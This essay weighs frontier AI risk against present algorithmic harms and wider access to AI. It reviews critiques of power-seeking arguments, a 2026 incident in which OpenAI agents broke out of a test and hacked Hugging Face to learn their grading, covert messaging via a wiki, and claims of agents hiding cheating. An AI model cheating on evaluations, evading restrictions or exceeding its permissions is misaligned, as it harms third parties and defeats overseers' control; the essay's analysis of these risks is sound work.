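The cost-benefit argument supports some of these demands better than others. Testing, incident reporting and security cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. A long pause could do a lot of harm by delaying the medicines and other benefits AI would have brought. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this kind of loss when they discuss very cautious regulation, and Jones notes that if AI lowers death rates, fairly large risks can be worth taking. Neither paper estimates the losses from a pause, so their results alone can't justify one.

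### Whether capable AI would seek power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a careful recent critique of the frontier case, Thorstad (2026) challenges the step from capable AI to AI that takes over. The paper starts from a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects agents with the right aims to be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use. He argues that some of the flawed agents will seek power over people, and that this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control.

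Advocates often support this with "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue it. Thorstad replies that finding something useful is different from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

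The way training goes wrong offers some support for that claim. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. In a real experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad objects that many of the real examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the scale of failure the argument needs. He gave the cancer task to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

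A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues can be illustrated with an agent that can enter either of two rooms, each leading to further states, or a state in which it is switched off permanently. Across all the ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states, staying on is usually better than switching off because it leaves more options. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then tend to enter that network. Either the danger is easy to fix, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to how a trained agent will behave. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, noting that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that this does not make him likely to harm her.

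The objection to the theorem is convincing. The GPT-4o exchange is much weaker evidence, because it records what a model said about an imaginary case, whereas the worry is about what agents do while pursuing a task. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had recently escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating, all against instructions. A system that can explain why cheating is wrong may still cheat. But cheating on a task is much less serious than seeking permanent power over humanity, and these cases don't fill the gap that Thorstad identified.

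Defenders could answer that his standard is too high. Carlsmith's argument requires only some flawed systems to seek power, and if companies run millions of agents, a small fraction might be enough. This is logically fair, but without instrumental convergence there is no general reason to expect any particular fraction, so defenders would need evidence from real systems.

Thorstad thinks that such doubts make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive priorities, and that the argument for existential AI risk should be as strong as the policy interest in it. That standard is reasonable for a pause but too strict for inexpensive measures. Someone who thinks Thorstad is probably right might still give the takeover argument a few percent chance of being correct, and that could be enough to justify testing, reporting and a modest research budget.

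Power-seeking by AI is also only part of the case for putting frontier risks first. In his speech, Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. A terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen, or a small group could use one to seize a government, even if the model had no goals of its own.

### Small probabilities and guesses

Another objection is that expected-value reasoning can justify anything. If a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of future people outweighs curing a disease today, then so does any other project that someone claims, without evidence, has the same chance of saving them.

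Shulman and Thornley accept much of this, so they leave out the trillions of possible future lives and count only present ones, which limits the stakes. By their conservative figures, lowering the risk of catastrophe this decade by one in a billion is worth about $646,000 to the United States, so a government could turn down any such scheme that cost more. The risk they start from is not tiny either. They estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

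This answers the objection that the probabilities are tiny, but not the objection that they are invented. The 1% figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The AI estimate is not based on any long-run record. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that Hinton himself says experts are guessing at the odds. This is a reason to prefer measures that would still be worthwhile if the guess were wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but not to do nothing, since the guess could be too low as well as too high. Low-cost testing and research may meet that standard. Spending Jones's 1% of GDP does not, because his model can stop recommending it if the risk is much lower.

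### Warnings from companies that profit

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology they warn about, and warning that a product could overpower humanity also promotes it as powerful. Critics call this "criti-hype". Bengio acknowledged in his speech that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but he said independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. Hinton is pleased that Anthropic warns about its own technology, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

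The objection is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, but it is weaker against people who give something up by speaking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the departing researcher's view. Christiano wants OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable research, although he sits on its foundation's board.

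Self-interest can also lead people to play down the danger. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) admits to years of "motivated reasoning". He had dismissed his colleagues' worries because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. Jensen Huang, who has attacked Hinton's predictions, runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training frontier models.

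Motives matter more when companies propose rules. A large developer can afford licences, audits and insurance that might keep a smaller competitor out of the market, so its support for licensing is weak evidence that licensing would make anyone safer. Making the assessors independent of the companies, as Bengio demands, would address part of this worry, but it would not make the rules cheaper for a small firm.

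## The case for putting present harms first

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to find out how the test would grade them, according to the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

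Many critics replied that AI was already hurting people and that governments should deal with that first. They usually combine three arguments. The evidence argument is that present harms have identifiable victims and known remedies. The justice argument is that the people harmed now have the least power, and that talk of "humanity" does not represent them. The interest argument is that stories about all-powerful AI flatter the companies that make it. This last argument gets the most attention but is the weakest. The other two would hold even if AI became extremely capable.

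### Known victims and known remedies

According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Lee Vinsel complained in 2024 that scholars who publicly denounce the harms of technology often choose to study the latest "emerging" technologies instead. Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, objected that few people use these technologies yet and that they are not causing actual harm. Governments could apply his point to policy by starting with harms that somebody can find, count and fix.

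Narayanan and Kapoor describe one such harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The software company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its predictions in testing were based partly on treatment that had already begun. A regulator would not need a theory about the future of AI to require tests that use only the information a hospital has when the prediction is made.

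Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, including in insurance and cases of suspected child maltreatment. Most of these uses rely on decades-old statistical methods. California's frontier law does not help someone when one of these simpler programs makes a wrong prediction about them. Progress in frontier AI will not prevent such errors either, unless somebody replaces the programs.

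The evidence argument is a good reason to act on known harms now, because money spent on them is likely to achieve something. It doesn't show that the best-documented harms are the largest. A known remedy can also go unused for years if nobody with authority wants to pay for it.

Since July, the argument for putting present harms first has also supported some of the frontier-risk agenda. The break-in at Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented it. Anyone who wants to start with documented, fixable harms should therefore support better security at frontier companies, though the incident is not evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

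### The people who bear the harm

In a cost-benefit calculation like Shulman and Thornley's, a disabled person in Arkansas whose home care was cut by an algorithm counts the same as anyone else. The justice argument is that she should count for more, for two reasons. She was already worse off than most people, so the same amount of help matters more to her. A state agency has also wronged her, which gives her a claim against it regardless of the total costs and benefits. A court would hear that claim without asking whether the money for the hearing could save more lives if spent on laboratory research.

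Powerful people such as senators and billionaires have selfish reasons to prevent extinction, because it threatens them too, but few of them will ever depend on Medicaid for a carer. The critics whom Leigh Phillips describes in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, also point to data theft, surveillance and the appalling conditions of data workers in the Global South. These workers have no vote in the countries where most of the largest AI companies are based. Black communities were absent from the safety abstracts that Silva and Oduro studied, which suggests that "humanity" can be a vague category in research too.

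One reply is that poor people would die in a catastrophe too, and would be least able to protect themselves. Longtermists can add that future people have less power than anyone alive, since they can't vote, sue or strike. Both replies are sound, so concern for the powerless does not by itself favour putting present harms first.

The claim to redress is harder to answer, because only people whom someone has already harmed can make it. It supports a minimum that includes notice of a decision, an explanation and an appeal, which governments should provide whatever else they spend money on. It does not settle how they should divide the rest of the budget.

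A more accurate AI program would make fewer mistakes, but the people it refused would still be owed a reason. An agency with more capable software would also have more power over the people who depend on it.

### Criti-hype

Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was writing about more than AI. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* also connects the idea with alarm about social media and biogenetics.

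The British socialist writer Richard Seymour applies the term to AI companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Saying that a machine could destroy everyone also makes it sound worth a large share of society's resources. The danger even becomes a reason to build it, on the grounds that conscientious people must do so before unscrupulous ones. Seymour accepts that Coxon is sincere, and that so is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. The argument about interests can therefore hold even if nobody is lying.

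The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", in a passage quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). They say both groups believe that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well if people make the right choices. Bender and Hanna have not softened their view since, and the description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the November episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, refers to "'AI safety' grifters".

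The "same coin" description fits some company executives. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. But the description doesn't fit much of the frontier agenda. Bengio thinks the companies could stop racing, and Sanders and Casar's ban would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable.

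In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball makes a more careful version of the argument. He argues that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic, when Bostrom and others had said similar things for years, because the industry has set the terms of the debate. In his account, it has promoted a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and it presents technical progress as a law of nature. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, for example, could only reply with a stunned "Wow" when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

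Ball is right that building a model doesn't make someone an authority on how armies, markets and governments will respond to it. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

In his Prospect essay, Ball says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. That can't be enough, because if the chance of extinction really were 10%, governments would have to act however badly the industry had framed the question. Ball needs a reason to think the number is too high, or that nobody can know it. Narayanan and Kapoor made the second argument in a 2024 essay, which held that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy.

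The term "criti-hype" has the same problem. Hype is exaggeration, so a critic has to show that a warning is exaggerated before calling it criti-hype, and cannot use the label as proof. Evidence that someone profits from the warning is not enough, because a profitable warning can still be sincere and true.

Both sides can also be challenged over who benefits from their arguments. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, points out that critics sometimes agree with "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who want to build general AI as fast as possible. Both groups can hold that hypothetical existential threats should not determine today's policy. Accelerationists stand to gain if governments accept that view, but this doesn't make the critics wrong.

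Many critics also argue that warnings about frontier AI distract from more immediate harms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, says that blindly believing such warnings means missing risks such as economic and social upheaval. Whether that happens depends on where attention and money go, not on who profits from the warnings.

### The exchange in Jacobin

The day after Seymour's article appeared, Jacobin published an answer to this line of argument, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that suspicion is reasonable after the expensive hype over cryptocurrency and the Metaverse and false alarms such as the "grey goo" that nanotechnology was supposed to produce. But he writes that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" was never that there are no wolves. Repeated false alarms make people slow to respond when a real wolf arrives,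 so they should check the evidence each time.

Some of Phillips's evidence comes from people and institutions that do not profit from AI. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about risks to the banking system, and the British government's AI Security Institute has turned from ethical concerns towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. This is good evidence that the worry is not only a sales pitch, but it gives less support to the claim about extinction, since Bailey's warning was about banks. Phillips recognises this, and argues that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit even if extinction is unlikely.

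Other writers on the left said the same. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) called for fear and aggressive regulation. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) argued that scepticism about what AI can do has distorted the judgement of otherwise realistic people.

A week after Phillips, Branko Marcetic made a different argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He does not deny that superintelligence could be dangerous, and he thinks the Hugging Face incident deserves investigation. But he considers the debate largely beside the point because AI already does immense harm. He argues that this harm occurs because AI is full of errors and people trust it anyway.

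His main example comes from CNN. In spring 2026 an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. The US military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation.

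Marcetic also cites a US attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, a tool made by Palantir, and had assumed that it would catch any errors. He adds that 95% of college students now use AI for their assignments and that graduates are leaving with worse memories and weaker critical thinking. The 95% figure is not itself evidence of that damage.

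The school attack is the strongest of these cases, because people died. The ship incident fits Marcetic's argument less well than he acknowledges. Nobody was hurt, and it matters because it might have led to war between two nuclear powers. Here Marcetic, like the people he criticises, is worried about a catastrophe that has not happened. The difference is that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong, and the remedy, checking the report before acting on it, is known to work.

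Phillips and Marcetic can both be right, because Phillips is arguing against people who dismiss catastrophic risk, and Marcetic mostly doesn't dismiss it. They disagree about which problems people should focus on first.

Marcetic's account also suggests a better version of the interest argument. If companies exaggerate what AI can do, soldiers and doctors may trust it before it is ready, so the hype would itself cause harm. This is plausible for ordinary sales claims but less obvious for warnings about extinction, since an analyst who had heard that AI deceives people might check its work more carefully.

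### What AI can do in 2026

Some critics go further and argue that AI is too limited to be a serious danger. According to Phillips, Bender and Hanna call AI elaborate autocomplete in *The AI Con*, meaning a program that pieces together patterns of words without understanding them.

Whether a system understands anything is a separate question from what it can do. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki site to pass messages to each other despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. These agents can hack even if they are only autocomplete. The *Obsolete* review describes a software engineer whose team gives its hardest problems to Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude solves them within minutes, while a few years ago the team might have discussed them for over an hour. This is one person's account, but it is hard to reconcile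 with the idea that these systems are good only for producing plausible text.

Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He accepts that researchers can sometimes predict what a model will do by describing its regular behaviour as a goal. But he denies that a goal of this kind can cause anything, let alone produce further goals such as self-preservation.

For a company under attack, though, the prediction matters most. The agents broke into another company's systems to complete a test, despite explicit instructions to stay off the web. A system that behaves like this is dangerous whether or not it has an inner life. Seymour's caution is more useful against the larger claim that such systems will try to take permanent power. As Thorstad argued, that claim needs its own evidence.

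Critics could drop the claim that AI is weak and keep most of their argument. If AI made fewer mistakes, some of the harms Marcetic cites would become rarer, but surveillance would become more effective and employers could replace more people.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a related view that does not depend on AI being weak. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can and should stay in control of it, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

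Their prediction rests on a distinction between methods, applications and adoption. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and organisations then have to change how they work. After Edison opened his first central power station, almost 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. By one estimate, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, so these figures are out of date.

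AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators slow it down. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites as examples the supervision of medical devices and the curbs on automated trading that followed the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. This is the basis for governing AI sector by sector, since each regulator already knows its field and can add rules as new uses appear.

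The approach suits the immediate-effects agenda, but it has gaps. Epic's sepsis program reached hospitals despite the supposed limits on how fast AI can be adopted. When an analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship, the answer could do damage without the Pentagon redesigning its procedures, because one person can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers do not have to wait either. The essay responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI's economic effects are slow but thinks its risks justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

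Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such measures would work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track, but AI has no similar bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather use those months to build resilience, for example by finding weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material. This would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But it would require several agencies to cooperate, and they admit that the US government is not known for doing that competently.

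People have attacked the "normal technology" label from both directions. Watters (2026), a critic of AI, rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is no better a refutation than the charge of criti-hype.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deploying systems, not from developing them, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. In their latest statement, from September 2026, they accept that they paid too little attention to such risks, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

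They think their broader view has held up, because people noticed the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is only partly reassuring, since people can count only the incidents they notice, and better agents might hide their misbehaviour better.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in controlling agents, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They see these standards as an important way to manage the pace of frontier AI development. They still think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, but their proposals overlap with much of what frontier advocates want.

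## The case for putting wider access to AI first

The frontier and immediate-effects agendas both aim to protect people from AI. Many governments of poorer countries worry more that their people will have to do without it, and that their clinics, schools and offices will get its benefits years after those in rich countries.

Bill Gates, whose foundation is one of the world's largest funders of global health, warned in Rwanda in July 2026 that bringing AI to Africa only after wealthier countries had benefited would deepen health inequality (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends about four. Gates wrote in an article carried by KT Press (2026) that closing this gap would take 180 years at the current pace.

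This argument has some of the strengths of both rival agendas, because the people who lack care are alive now, easy to count and very numerous. It is weaker on whether AI can supply much of the missing care, which only trials in clinics can settle. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, reports that Gates acknowledges a "potential bias" because of his financial ties to the technology industry. As with warnings from AI companies, this is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

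### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Access was a marginal topic when the international AI summits began and has since become a central one. The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit, and 28 countries and the European Union backed its declaration. At Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official goals, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing frontier risks. France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, was the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

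The official texts show how far the subject has changed from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) to the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which is on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Absent |
| Rights, bias and privacy | On a list of issues that governments need to address | Absent |
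| Security | Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions |
| Poorer countries | One sentence on helping them build AI capacity | Affordable access to AI resources for "all countries" |

The word "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text and never in the Delhi text, which also lacks "safety", "harm" and "frontier".

The Delhi declaration's wording doesn't support reading this as a victory for the immediate-effects agenda. At Bletchley, governments named fairness, human oversight and data protection as matters for action, although their plan for further work covered only frontier risk. At Delhi, they wrote about skills, energy use and access to services but left out protections against unfair treatment by AI. Efforts to protect people from frontier risk and from AI's immediate harms both lost ground. Neither declaration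 is binding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the Delhi text.

Reports differ on how many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) gives 88 nations, but that number included international organisations. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. That makes 89 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The embassy's list has 87 countries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

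The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying that everyone had accepted the aim of making AI "reach everyone in society". The declaration had broad support, including endorsements from the United States, China and Russia, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the embassy's list. Nigeria, which attended Bletchley, and South Africa are both missing. Countries can be missing for many reasons other than disagreement, but the declaration is still better evidence of what India wanted than of what Africa's governments want.

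### Investment pledges and group photographs

Critics complain that the summits have turned into trade fairs, and much at the Delhi summit supports that view. Outlook Business reports pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure, and a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 students who pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly. The declaration contains no funding commitment, and governments mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines in it.

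The complaint describes the event fairly, but investment is not a distraction from access, because wider access requires new data centres. The weakness of the pledges is that investors expect a return, and a data centre that serves paying customers in a large city does not give a rural clinic an internet connection.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists its two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) as prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use, which puts safety back on the programme alongside access. The Swiss Federal Council has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping the event. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it says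 that it expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political outcomes.

That rule addresses part of the trade-fair complaint, but it cannot make governments agree. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants the participation of developing countries to be one of the main questions. He was speaking in July at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, which drew people from more than 170 countries, far more than endorsed the Delhi text. The Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey argues in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) that the summit must end with more than a nice group photo.

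### What a clinic needs before AI is useful

A clinic needs computing power for every answer it gets from an AI model, even if it never trains one. It can run a small model on its own machine, which requires suitable hardware, or send questions to a rented machine in a data centre, which requires a reliable internet connection. Both options need electricity. In the Delhi declaration, governments called robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites" for using AI.

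The model must also work in the patient's language. Companies train models mostly on text from the internet, where many African languages hardly appear. Mark Suzman, head of the Gates Foundation, told the Associated Press that AI must work well in all local languages, not just in English and, to some extent, Mandarin. Testing matters as much as training, because a model that gives safe medical advice in English may not do so in Kinyarwanda. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed* (2026) reports a commitment at Delhi to test AI in under-represented languages.

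Someone also has to use the tool and notice when it is wrong. Access is therefore hardest to provide where the need is greatest, because a country short of nurses is also short of people who can check the tool's advice.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for such work. According to Pollard, about $400 million is for education, $400 million for healthcare, $100 million for agriculture and $100 million for language data. Suzman called the pledge a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on commercial products.

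One of the foundation's programmes puts AI into primary care. OpenAI announced in *Horizon 1000* (2026) that it and the foundation would together commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. They aim to reach 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The work starts in Rwanda, and Health Policy Watch reports that it will later extend to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. The tools are meant to help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Gates says they will support staff, not replace them.

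The budget comes to $50,000 per clinic, but part of that is technology and support rather than cash. It could pay for software, training and some equipment, but it will achieve little in a clinic without reliable power. TechTrendsKE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems* notes that the plan assumes stable electricity.

The target is also a number of clinics, with no figure for patients treated or deaths prevented. Gates told the World Economic Forum in January that he hoped to make care "if possible, twice as efficient". If every Rwandan health worker could do twice as much, the country would have the equivalent of two workers per 1,000 people. That would be a large improvement, but still half of what the World Health Organization recommends.

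TechTrendsKE worries that donors now present AI as compensation for shrinking aid: "Fewer people, better tools." In *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026), Suzman says that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. But finance ministers may still treat AI as a substitute for that funding.

### When a government withholds a model

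The case for wider access conflicts with the frontier agenda over how companies release their strongest models. Many frontier advocates favour staged release, in which a small group gets a model first and everyone else has to wait. This gives testers time to find dangerous uses. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, organisations in the group can also repair their systems before attackers get the same help.

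On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how this can work in practice when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

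Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Fortune (2026).

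The delay probably did little harm to primary care, since a nurse who wants help with guidelines or paperwork can often use a weaker model. But withdrawing a model is worse than launching it late, because a clinic may already depend on it. The order in which access came back is also a problem, because a hospital in Nairobi may be as vulnerable to hackers as one in Chicago, but only the Chicago hospital could have counted as a trusted domestic organisation.

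Supporters of frontier regulation need not defend the June order, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called "entirely arbitrary". The order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), rather than a formal test against agreed thresholds. Rules announced in advance would at least let foreign customers plan, but the administration reportedly finished a framework for releasing frontier models in early August and declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

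Health ministries that want to avoid this uncertainty can turn to open models, which anyone can download and keep. The American framework leaves these models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and some of the most advanced are Chinese. Stratfor argues that the American limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. Open models appeal to ministries because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. This also worries frontier advocates, since nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

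Kapoor and Narayanan say open models are only months behind the best. If they are right, restricting a frontier model delays foreign clinics' progress by a few months and gives only a few months of protection. Governments could reduce the delay further by restricting particular dangerous abilities instead of whole models, and by admitting foreign hospitals and health ministries to the trusted group. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks the model is too dangerous for anyone to use.

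### Who bears the mistakes

The other main objection to putting access first is that adopting AI without protections shifts risk onto the poor. Gates himself asks how to protect the people most vulnerable to AI's harms, but Pollard reports that Gates's foundation focuses more on spreading the benefits than on funding safeguards. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis program had doctors who could notice its mistakes. A clinic with one overworked nurse is less likely to catch such errors, and its patients are less likely to find a lawyer like Arkansas's Kevin De Liban.

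Supporters of wider access can reply that AI should be compared with the care people get now. If there is no nurse within a day's walk, a tool that is sometimes wrong may still save lives, and holding it to the standards of a rich hospital could leave patients with nothing. This reply is good where AI provides a service that didn't exist before, but much weaker where a program replaces an official who decided who gets a benefit, because applicants could question the official.

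Even in clinics, the reply justifies only tools that improve on present care, so someone has to record the tools' errors. OpenAI promised in its announcement of Horizon 1000 to learn "openly" and to judge success by what improves care, but it described no procedure for reporting errors or handling patients' complaints.

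## The case for treating the two as one agenda

Some researchers argue that the frontier and immediate-effects agendas belong together because they overlap. For example, clinics that use AI need a way to report its mistakes, and Yoshua Bengio wants a shared system for reporting incidents with frontier models. These researchers disagree about whether the agendas are joined by the problems themselves, the policies that would help, or the chance that today's harms will build up into an existential catastrophe.

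### Connected problems

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake. Decisions about today's systems shape the methods and institutions available for managing more advanced ones. Thinking about the longer term can also show which present decisions will be hard to reverse.

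Two failures of very different systems support treating the two agendas as one. Epic's tests of its sepsis program were misleading, and OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking Hugging Face. In both cases, a good score would have been a poor guide to how the system would behave in use, so someone who has learned to design better tests for hospital software knows something useful about testing frontier models.

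The remedies have less in common. A better test would have exposed the sepsis program's errors, but a company running agents also has to contain and monitor them. The connection is a good reason for researchers to read each other's work, but a weaker reason to give both problems to the same regulator.

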